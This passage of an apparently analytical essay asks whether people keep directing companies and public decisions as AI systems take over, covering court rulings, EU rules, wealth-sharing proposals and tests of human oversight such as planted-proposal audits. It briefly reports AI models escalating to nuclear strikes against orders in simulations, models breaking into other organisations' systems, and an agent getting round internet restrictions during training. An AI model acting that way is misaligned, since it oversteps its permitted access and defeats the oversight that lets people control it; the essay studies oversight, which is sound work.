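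On 8 October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition MPs to strike out the decrees' references to Diella, and it gave its reasons a month later. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) reports that the court found Diella to be a tool for processing data, with no legal personality and no seat in the cabinet. The court added that using a tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The rules on who may become a minister therefore didn't apply to Diella, according to a passage of the ruling in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two judges disagreed because they thought that calling a program a minister was more than a matter of image, since the office requires a person who answers for its decisions.

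No one has shown that Diella, despite the title of minister, has the power to decide a tender, while Daniel's system decides everything without a title.

The ruling might not prevent full delegation if Albania starts using AI to judge bids. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court called for human oversight and a way to suspend the system, and left responsibility with the official who legally holds the power. An official who signed every ranking without reading it would still be responsible. She might also have less influence than the agency that maintains Diella. Prosecutors accuse managers there of rigging tenders for bribes, although ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella to do it.

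### Decisions in war

Keeping decisions with people is hardest in war. An air-defence crew that takes two minutes longer to review a decision than its opponent may be killed. But skipping the review can also be disastrous, because a mistake can kill civilians or start a wider war.

Commanders can keep some control over automatic weapons by setting rules in advance. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic gun against incoming missiles has no time to approve each shot, but he has already chosen what the gun may fire at and when. This works because the targets are easy to define. It works much less well for choosing what to attack in a city, where a general rule leaves most of the difficult judgements to the system.

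Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an American programme meant to gather and interpret information with increasing speed and autonomy so that commanders can decide faster. The programme also includes plans to connect nuclear command and communications. They cite simulations in which five language models, playing national leaders, all tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In a later study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes. The models in both studies are old, and simulated leaders face no real consequences, so we can't infer from these results how often a current system would do this.

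A state can make slow decisions about nuclear weapons less dangerous by having submarines that would survive a first attack. It then doesn't have to answer a warning within minutes, because it can still retaliate later. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A broader agreement would be hard to check. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty could use a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable test exists for AI. An inspector could confirm that an officer's approval is part of the procedure, but not that the officer thinks before giving it. Each side would therefore have reason to suspect that the other had delegated fully to AI, and reason to do the same.

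### Rules that require a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

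Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and European regulators say that human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A clerk's signature on the refusal doesn't change that. Article 22 can therefore put a person back in charge of a decision that somebody contests, but most people may never contest one.

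Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many that sort job applicants or assess benefit claims. Suppliers must build them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Another article requires those who use the systems to appoint competent people to oversee them. Article 14 doesn't require a human to sign off every algorithm that influences public administration, although DW describes the act that way. It requires that people be able to direct the system, whether or not they do. The system that hires Daniel's drivers could therefore meet the design rules.

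These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment has delayed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

Company law usually requires a human director. In Delaware every director of an ordinary corporation must be a natural person, and in Britain at least one must be. Delaware courts have sometimes also required directors to inform themselves before approving a decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without having read the agreement. The next year the legislature allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for that kind of carelessness, and most large companies did so. The requirement for a human director still puts a person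 on the board, but it doesn't ensure that the person studies the decisions.

A September 2026 California law forbids employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. By itself, such a ban may preserve little human control, because a manager can take part by approving a list of fifty names in a minute without affecting who is fired. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in October 2025, would have required a human reviewer to gather other relevant information when an employer relied mainly on the software. That comes closer to preserving human direction, because a manager who has read a worker's file can find a reason to disagree that didn't come from the AI.

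Sahoo proposes reserving some high-impact public decisions for human deliberation even if AI would decide them better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't use it. This fits Huang and Vishnoi's finding that a person who always keeps a fixed share of the tasks never loses her skill completely. But officials would need time as well as the right to decide, and an officer with 2.4 minutes for each claim can't deliberate much.

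### Shelter from competition

Owners and officials can also keep making decisions themselves if they lose little by being slow. Most officials have this protection because their agency is a monopoly. Someone who needs a passport, for example, can't go to a faster office. A haulier with the only licence on an island could decide slowly without losing customers. But a monopoly protects owners who delegate fully too, since they won't lose customers if their AI system performs badly.

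Officials can use subsidies to compensate owners for the profit they give up. Marta's region could, for example, pay any haulier that keeps a depot open. If the payment were large enough, Daniel's system would keep one open too, and the region's officials would have directed where his trucks go without asking him.

A tax that falls only on fully delegated capital could narrow the growth gap, but a flat tax on all capital doesn't. If the gap were 2 percentage points, an annual tax of about 2% on fully delegated capital would cancel it. Owners who delegate fully would then have a strong reason to claim that they direct, so the tax office would have to distinguish owners who direct through meetings, as Marta does, from those who only sign once a month.

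Agreements between rivals can protect people who take their time. If all hauliers agreed to leave a week for every bid, Marta's Thursday meeting would not put her at a disadvantage. Competition law may forbid companies from making such an agreement, but governments can impose the same delay. Large public contracts in the EU, for example, normally stay open to bids for at least 30 days.

Two recent decisions by Anthropic bear on how far AI companies can slow down while competing. In February 2026 it withdrew a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Yet in August, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for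 several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI also paused some of its training in September, after one of its agents got round restrictions on internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools.

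Each company paused without waiting for the other to agree. Both had had serious incidents, which gave them more reason to stop and meant that neither could expect its rival to move ahead unhindered. These pauses are evidence that companies can stop for weeks after a visible failure despite competition. Anthropic's decision in February suggests that a company may be much less willing to promise an open-ended pause before anything has gone wrong.

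### Giving citizens votes over capital

A government could also try to raise the directed share by giving more people a say over capital. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare proposals for sharing wealth if AI came to do most human work, ranking them by how much control over capital each gives citizens.

| Proposal | How citizens could influence companies | What could leave them with little influence |
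|---|---|---|
| Basic income | They elect the lawmakers who tax and regulate companies | A company moves abroad, or the state stops listening to voters |
| Public fund | They elect a government that votes the fund's shares | Officials accept an AI's voting advice unread |
| Individual shares | They vote their own shares | The shares carry no votes, or few people use them |
| Individual shares with "kill switches" | Each owner can direct, stop or destroy particular machines | Owners don't know when to act, or an attacker takes over the switch |

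The last proposal is partly a thought experiment. Workers can stop production by going on strike, and Trammell and Ho suggest that switches could give people a similar power once robots do the work.

They rank individual shares above a public fund because citizens can vote their own shares without going through a government, but they acknowledge that an active, democratically run fund might in some ways give citizens more control. For example, suppose citizens own 10% of every large company. A fund can cast the whole 10% for one side. If citizens hold the shares themselves, vote 28% of them, as individual American investors did in 2025, and split 60 to 40, the larger side leads by only 0.56% of all votes.

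However, the fund's votes would only loosely follow citizens' wishes. People choose a government every few years based on its position on schools, taxes and many other issues, and hardly any of them will base their choice on how the fund should treat a merger. If the fund's managers also delegated fully to AI, citizens would lose their influence over a tenth of every company at once. Individual shareholders could also all end up following the same AI adviser, but any of them could stop without waiting for an election.

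Individual shares raise the human share if they come from capital that no person owned before, even if nobody votes them. A public fund lowers it if the state buys shares from people, because a state isn't a person, but citizens may still gain influence over companies.

Trammell and Ho also consider giving people money and letting them buy voting shares if they want control. They mention three reasons a state might provide the shares itself: people may save too little or invest badly, concentrated control of capital may harm everyone else, and one large fund may be cheaper to run than millions of small portfolios. A basic income would depend on the state continuing to pay people whose work it no longer needs. Trammell and Ho think the state might do so, since rich countries already support many people who can't work. But a pensioner today can vote, and her children's taxes pay for her pension.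 If AI did all the work, the taxes would have to come from whoever owned the machines, or from companies whose owners no longer decided anything.

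## Tests that could show whether this is happening

People could own 90% of all capital for decades while directing less and less of it, and ownership figures would not show the decline. Suppose Ines and Paul each own 45 units of capital out of 100, and no person owns the other 10. Ines directs 80% of her holding and Paul directs 20% of his, so together they direct 45 × 0.8 + 45 × 0.2 = 45 units, or 45% of all capital. Twenty years later, Ines owns 15 units and still directs 80% of them, while Paul owns 75 and directs 10%. Together they still own 90% of all capital, but they now direct only 15 × 0.8 + 75 × 0.1 = 19.5 units, or 19.5%.

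Even if Paul had kept directing 20% of his capital, the directed share would have fallen to 27%. Most of the drop therefore comes from capital moving to the owner who directs less, as premise 2 predicts. To find this out, a statistician would need to know how much capital each owner has and how much of it they direct.

Share registers record holdings, but nobody records direction (d), the difference an owner's wishes make to an outcome. Researchers would have to estimate it from a sample of decisions. Suppose an owner's d is 0.85 over depots, 0.2 over contracts and 0.4 over hiring, and that depots account for 40% of the money at stake, contracts for 50% and hiring for 10%. Weighted by money, her average d is 0.34 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.48. If the researchers weighted every decision equally, the average would be close to 0.2, because nearly all her company's decisions are about contracts. Weighting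 by money is also imperfect, because a depot that employs twelve people may matter more to her than the money at stake there would suggest. She could set the weights herself before the researchers draw the sample.

Five kinds of test could then show which premises hold.

| Test | Data | Result the argument predicts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of firms | Yearly capital, and how much of the AI's work anyone reviews, for firms with similar AI | Firms grow faster if nobody reviews | Firms with reviewing owners grow as fast or faster |
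| Outages and bans | Decisions and results before, during and after owners have to decide | Fully delegated firms do worse, and their owners choose differently from the AI | Owners make much the same choices, about as well |
| Override audits | Approval logs, with planted proposals the owner wouldn't want | Owners catch few of them | Owners who seldom override still catch most |
| Changed wishes | Outcomes after researchers randomly change what owners want | Outcomes stay the same | Outcomes follow the new wishes |
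| Simulated markets | Capital of teams randomly told to review or not to | Teams that don't review end up with most of the capital | Reviewing teams keep their share |

### Growth of firms

Most existing research compares firms that use AI with firms that don't, which would put Marta and Daniel in the same group. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) lists several such studies, including one by Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson. They found that American firms that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster, mainly by introducing new products, and that the growth was concentrated among larger firms. AI could not yet run any part of a company by itself in those years.

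*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of more than 12,000 European and American firms from 2019 to 2024. European firms that used AI or big-data analytics had about 16% more turnover per employee than other firms of similar size and age in the same country, sector and year. Controlling for investment, profitability, debt and total assets reduced the difference to 2.8%. Most of the 16% was therefore probably an advantage that successful firms already had when they adopted AI.

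To deal with the remaining bias, Aldasoro and colleagues matched each European firm with five similar American ones and treated it as an AI user if most of them used AI. This raised the estimate to 4.1%. But they matched firms partly on innovation and management practices, which can raise productivity with or without AI, so some of the 4.1% may still be due to good management.

Their descriptive figures also include a measure closer to the growth gap. Fixed assets grew by an average of 13% a year both in firms that used AI and in firms that didn't, so there is no sign in these figures that capital was moving towards AI users. The comparison has no controls and ends in 2024, so it is weak evidence about agents that run companies today.

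The survey asked whether firms used AI in parts of the business or had organised the entire business around it, and Aldasoro and colleagues counted both answers as adoption. Separating the two answers would be easy and might be informative, although an owner can organise a whole company around AI and still review the AI's proposals.

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, do separate degrees of use. They had an AI model score what large American companies wrote about AI in their annual filings, from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business). In 2025, 11% of firms scored 5 and 10% scored 4. Higher scores had no significant association with revenue per employee. Profit margins followed a J-curve, lower at first and higher once AI is deeply integrated. Yu and colleagues make no claim about cause. Their scale also measures how widely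 a firm uses AI, so Marta could score 5 as easily as Daniel.

Investment funds offer a more direct measure of returns. One version of *Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2–4% more a year than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk (another version of the abstract gives 3–5%). Other kinds of funds saw no significant gain. The paper attributes the advantage partly to the hedge funds' AI talent, so skilled people seem to have helped make the AI profitable.

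### What a growth test would need

Companies that adopt AI early differ from the rest in ways that affect growth. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) examines when listed American companies first bought OpenAI's enterprise product. Among otherwise similar companies, one with twice as many employees was between 1 and 1.6 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year. Companies with more revenue per employee also tended to adopt earlier. If large, productive companies are also the first to delegate fully, their growth will seem to come from delegating.

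Growth can also cause delegation. Daniel raised his system's spending limit each time the system reached it, so a faster-growing company would have had a higher limit even if the limit didn't help it grow. Researchers would need to know when each owner stopped reviewing and how fast the company was growing before then.

Owners may also misreport how much they decide. A chief executive who approves everything the AI proposes may sincerely say in a survey that she makes the important decisions. Suppose the true growth gap is 2 points, half the owners delegate fully, and a fifth of each group give the wrong answer. The measured gap is then 1.2 points, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many firms as detecting a 2-point gap would.

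A study comparing the growth of firms whose owners delegate fully to AI with that of firms whose owners direct would need a large sample, because growth varies so much between firms. In Aldasoro and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of yearly growth in fixed assets is 75 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap, the study would need about 22,000 yearly observations of each kind of owner. A few extreme firms cause much of that variation. If growth were normally distributed and the middle 80% of firms grew between −18% and 38%, as in the survey, about 1,900 observations of each kind would be enough.

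### Outages and bans

When an AI service fails, its users have to decide for themselves or wait, and they don't control when this happens. This removes some of the bias in comparing firms, because the outage affects good and bad managers alike.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected 5,868 AI and related computing outages from 2025 and 2026 and compared them with automated trading on Ethereum, a public ledger that records trades and the programs that make them. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 0.67 of its usual level (95% interval 0.49 to 0.92). Over four days it was about 15% below normal. Trading to exploit price differences between exchanges stayed at 0.99 of its usual rate (interval 0.96 to 1.02).

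The traders evidently needed AI to write their programs but not to run them. Nobody approves each trade the programs make, but no AI service decides the trades either, so a test that counted unreviewed decisions would wrongly class these traders as delegating fully to AI. A similar study of hauliers could compare routine bids with changes in their line of business during an AI outage. If Daniel's company kept bidding under old rules but nobody could decide whether to enter a new line of business, he would depend on the AI for the more important choice.

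Earlier outage studies are now mostly of historical interest. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that American share trading fell during eight ChatGPT outages in 2023, which lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. Two articles from the researchers' university give different figures for the fall, about 10% in Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and about 6% in Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. Trading did not fall until about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to understand the news and not to place orders. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found 5.6% less volume and 6.3% fewer trades among small investors during outages.

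Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 lasted longer than an outage. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared software developers in Italy with those elsewhere. The Italian developers were less likely to release software on the first two business days of the ban, but they soon recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that their productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. Both papers may underestimate the effect, because some people got round the ban and, as *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot was still available.

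All these events took away the AI's advice as well as its power to act. Marta would lose money in an outage too, but that would show only that AI is useful. Testing premise 1 requires changing the amount of review while the AI keeps working.

A change in a product's default settings can provide a test. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that on several plans an automated check would replace users' approval of each action by its programming agent. Enterprise customers were to get the new default later. With access to customers' records, researchers could compare those who had switched with those still waiting. They would need data on the customers' profits, because an agent can produce more code without producing more money. The study would compare human review with automated review, since the new default still blocks some actions.

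### Auditing overrides

Suppose an owner's log shows 400 proposals in a year and no overrides. If she overrode 0.75% of proposals on average, the chance of seeing no overrides in 400 would be about 5%, so her true rate is probably below 0.75%. But we can't tell from the log whether she agrees with the proposals or has stopped reading them.

An auditor could separate the two explanations by planting 40 proposals that contradict her wishes and blocking any she approves before they take effect. If she caught 10, her catch rate would be 25%, with a 95% interval of about 14–40%. If she caught all 40, the interval would start at about 91%, and her silence on the 400 real proposals would suggest she agreed with them. If she caught none, her rate would be below about 7%.

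The catch rate can be used to estimate how much an owner directs through vetoes. Suppose she approves 98% of the proposals she wants and 75% of those she doesn't. Her direction (d) over whether a proposal goes ahead is then 0.98 − 0.75 = 0.23. This estimate leaves out any direction she has because the AI anticipates her wishes.

The audit gives some evidence about anticipation. If 11 of the 400 real proposals had gone against her wishes and she had a 25% chance of catching each, the chance of her catching none would be 0.75¹¹, or about 4%. She has therefore probably approved no more than about ten unwanted proposals. If her catch rate is really 14%, the limit is nearly twenty. So if real unwanted proposals are as easy to spot as the planted ones, she could be a poor reviewer and still have a system that usually does what she wants.

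The owner's wishes must be recorded before the audit starts. Otherwise an auditor might plant a livestock contract that she would now be glad to have, and count her approval as a failure. She must also consent to the audit without knowing when it will happen, because people read more carefully when they expect a trick. Forty planted proposals among 400 real ones might make her suspicious within weeks, so the auditor should spread them over a longer period.

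Anthropic ran a similar test. It paid 1,053 testers to work on a programming task and, partway through, replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was comparing them with an automated check that it was about to make standard. Still, the decline within a session is what we would expect if the argument is right about owners who have to approve many proposals.

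People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. An auditor who looked only at permissions would conclude that hardly anyone directs the agent, even though many users may be directing it through plans. An audit therefore has to plant proposals at every level where an owner makes decisions.

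Researchers can also use logs to track how delegation changes over time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis, in which new users let the programming agent act without approval for the whole session about 20% of the time, and experienced users did so more often. Daniel's delegation changed in the same direction. The increase could mean that people stop caring what the agent does, or that they learn which tasks it does the way they want. Only planted proposals or changed wishes could distinguish these explanations.

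### Changing what an owner wants

The most direct test of premise 3 is to change an owner's wishes and see whether the outcome changes. Researchers could start by running 200 copies of Daniel's system in a simulated haulage market, telling 100 that he wants a regional company and 100 that he doesn't care. If the company stays regional in 80 runs with the first instruction and 65 with the second, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 27 points.

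But this would measure how well the system obeys an instruction that the real Daniel never gives. To account for his silence, researchers would have to change what he wants and let him decide whether to act on it. They could recruit a few hundred owners, promise a random half of them €50,000 if a certain depot is still open in a year, and promise the others the same amount if it has closed. If about as many depots stay open in both groups, the owners have little influence over them. Owners might ignore a small payment, so the test would also show how strongly they have to want something before they act.

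Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the office market in which agents traded employees' belongings, has some evidence on whether owners' instructions affect results. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for asking price, the aggressive instruction had no significant effect. It didn't help buyers pay less either. Owners seem to have influenced the results through the prices they named and hardly at all through bargaining style, although an experiment with 69 people could easily have missed a modest effect of style.

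The employees chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggressive bargaining may have differed in other ways. But Anthropic assigned the AI model at random in two of its four runs. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The choice of model, which the employees didn't make or know about, had a clearer effect than the bargaining style they asked for.

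Other evidence suggests instead that owners who delegate keep some influence. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites experiments by Imas and colleagues in which the results of delegated bargaining still varied a good deal with the person the agent represented. But this may be because some people write better instructions than others, in which case the results would vary without everyone getting more of what they wanted.

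A more exact experiment could borrow from *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that negotiate for a user over things like refunds and medical bills. The other side follows a fixed policy and uses the same seven tactics in every situation, so differences in the results come from the agent. Researchers could also keep the agent fixed and vary only what the user wants.

### Simulated markets with both kinds of owner

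A simulated market could test premises 1 and 2 together, because researchers can randomly assign which teams review the AI's decisions. They could give every team the same AI and starting capital, have half the teams review and approve the AI's decisions, and have all teams reinvest what they earn. If not reviewing raised growth by 2 percentage points a round, the reviewing teams' share of the capital would fall from 50% to about 35% after 30 rounds. Each team would also need a private aim besides profit, such as serving a certain town, so that researchers could measure whether teams got what they wanted as well as how much they earned.

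The bargaining games run by Zhu and colleagues come closest to such a test, but players chose when to delegate. The other players also couldn't tell whether a person or an AI had made an offer, so players who delegated couldn't gain from visible commitment.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) varies the amount of review in a simulation without human players. A shopping platform and its sellers learn to exploit AI shopping agents that favour products in certain positions. If consumers never override their agents, the combined harm is 37.1%. It falls to 29.7% if they override a fifth of the recommendations and to 15.1% if they override half. However, in the model, a consumer who overrides always picks the best product and spends no time finding it. Real reviewers make mistakes and take time, so the experiment needs real people.

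The results would also depend on how long teams have to decide. The reviewing teams would almost certainly lose if bids closed after ten seconds, but they might win if bids stayed open for a week. Researchers should therefore test several deadlines and compare them with those in real industries. If review lost money only when deadlines were under a minute, that would support the argument as it applies to share trading, but hardly as it applies to haulage.

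### What is feasible now

An audit with planted proposals is the most feasible of the five. Programming agents already log what people approve, and Anthropic's experiment shows that a company can run such an audit with a thousand people. But the experiment did not record what each person wanted beforehand, and its participants would not have faced the consequences of a mistake. Audits are also needed outside programming, in loans, acquisitions and hiring, where approval records are usually private. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds a similar gap in the research. Some studies have no data, and those that do rely largely on artificial checking tasks.

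Researchers could also use few resources today to test copies of an AI system that are given different instructions. But only a study of real owners could show whether owners notice when something matters to them and speak up in time.

The surveys and filings used to study AI adoption lack the most basic variable for the growth test, which is whether anyone reads an AI's decisions before they take effect. The European survey could add a question such as "Of the last ten large decisions that AI proposed, how many did a person read first?" It has usable figures on asset growth for about 7,700 firms a year. If 5% of those firms delegated fully and answered honestly, about three years of data could reveal a 2-point gap in growth between them and the rest, with extreme cases set aside. Researchers would still need a sample of company logs to check the answers. They would also have to find owners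 who stopped reviewing decisions for reasons unrelated to their companies' performance.
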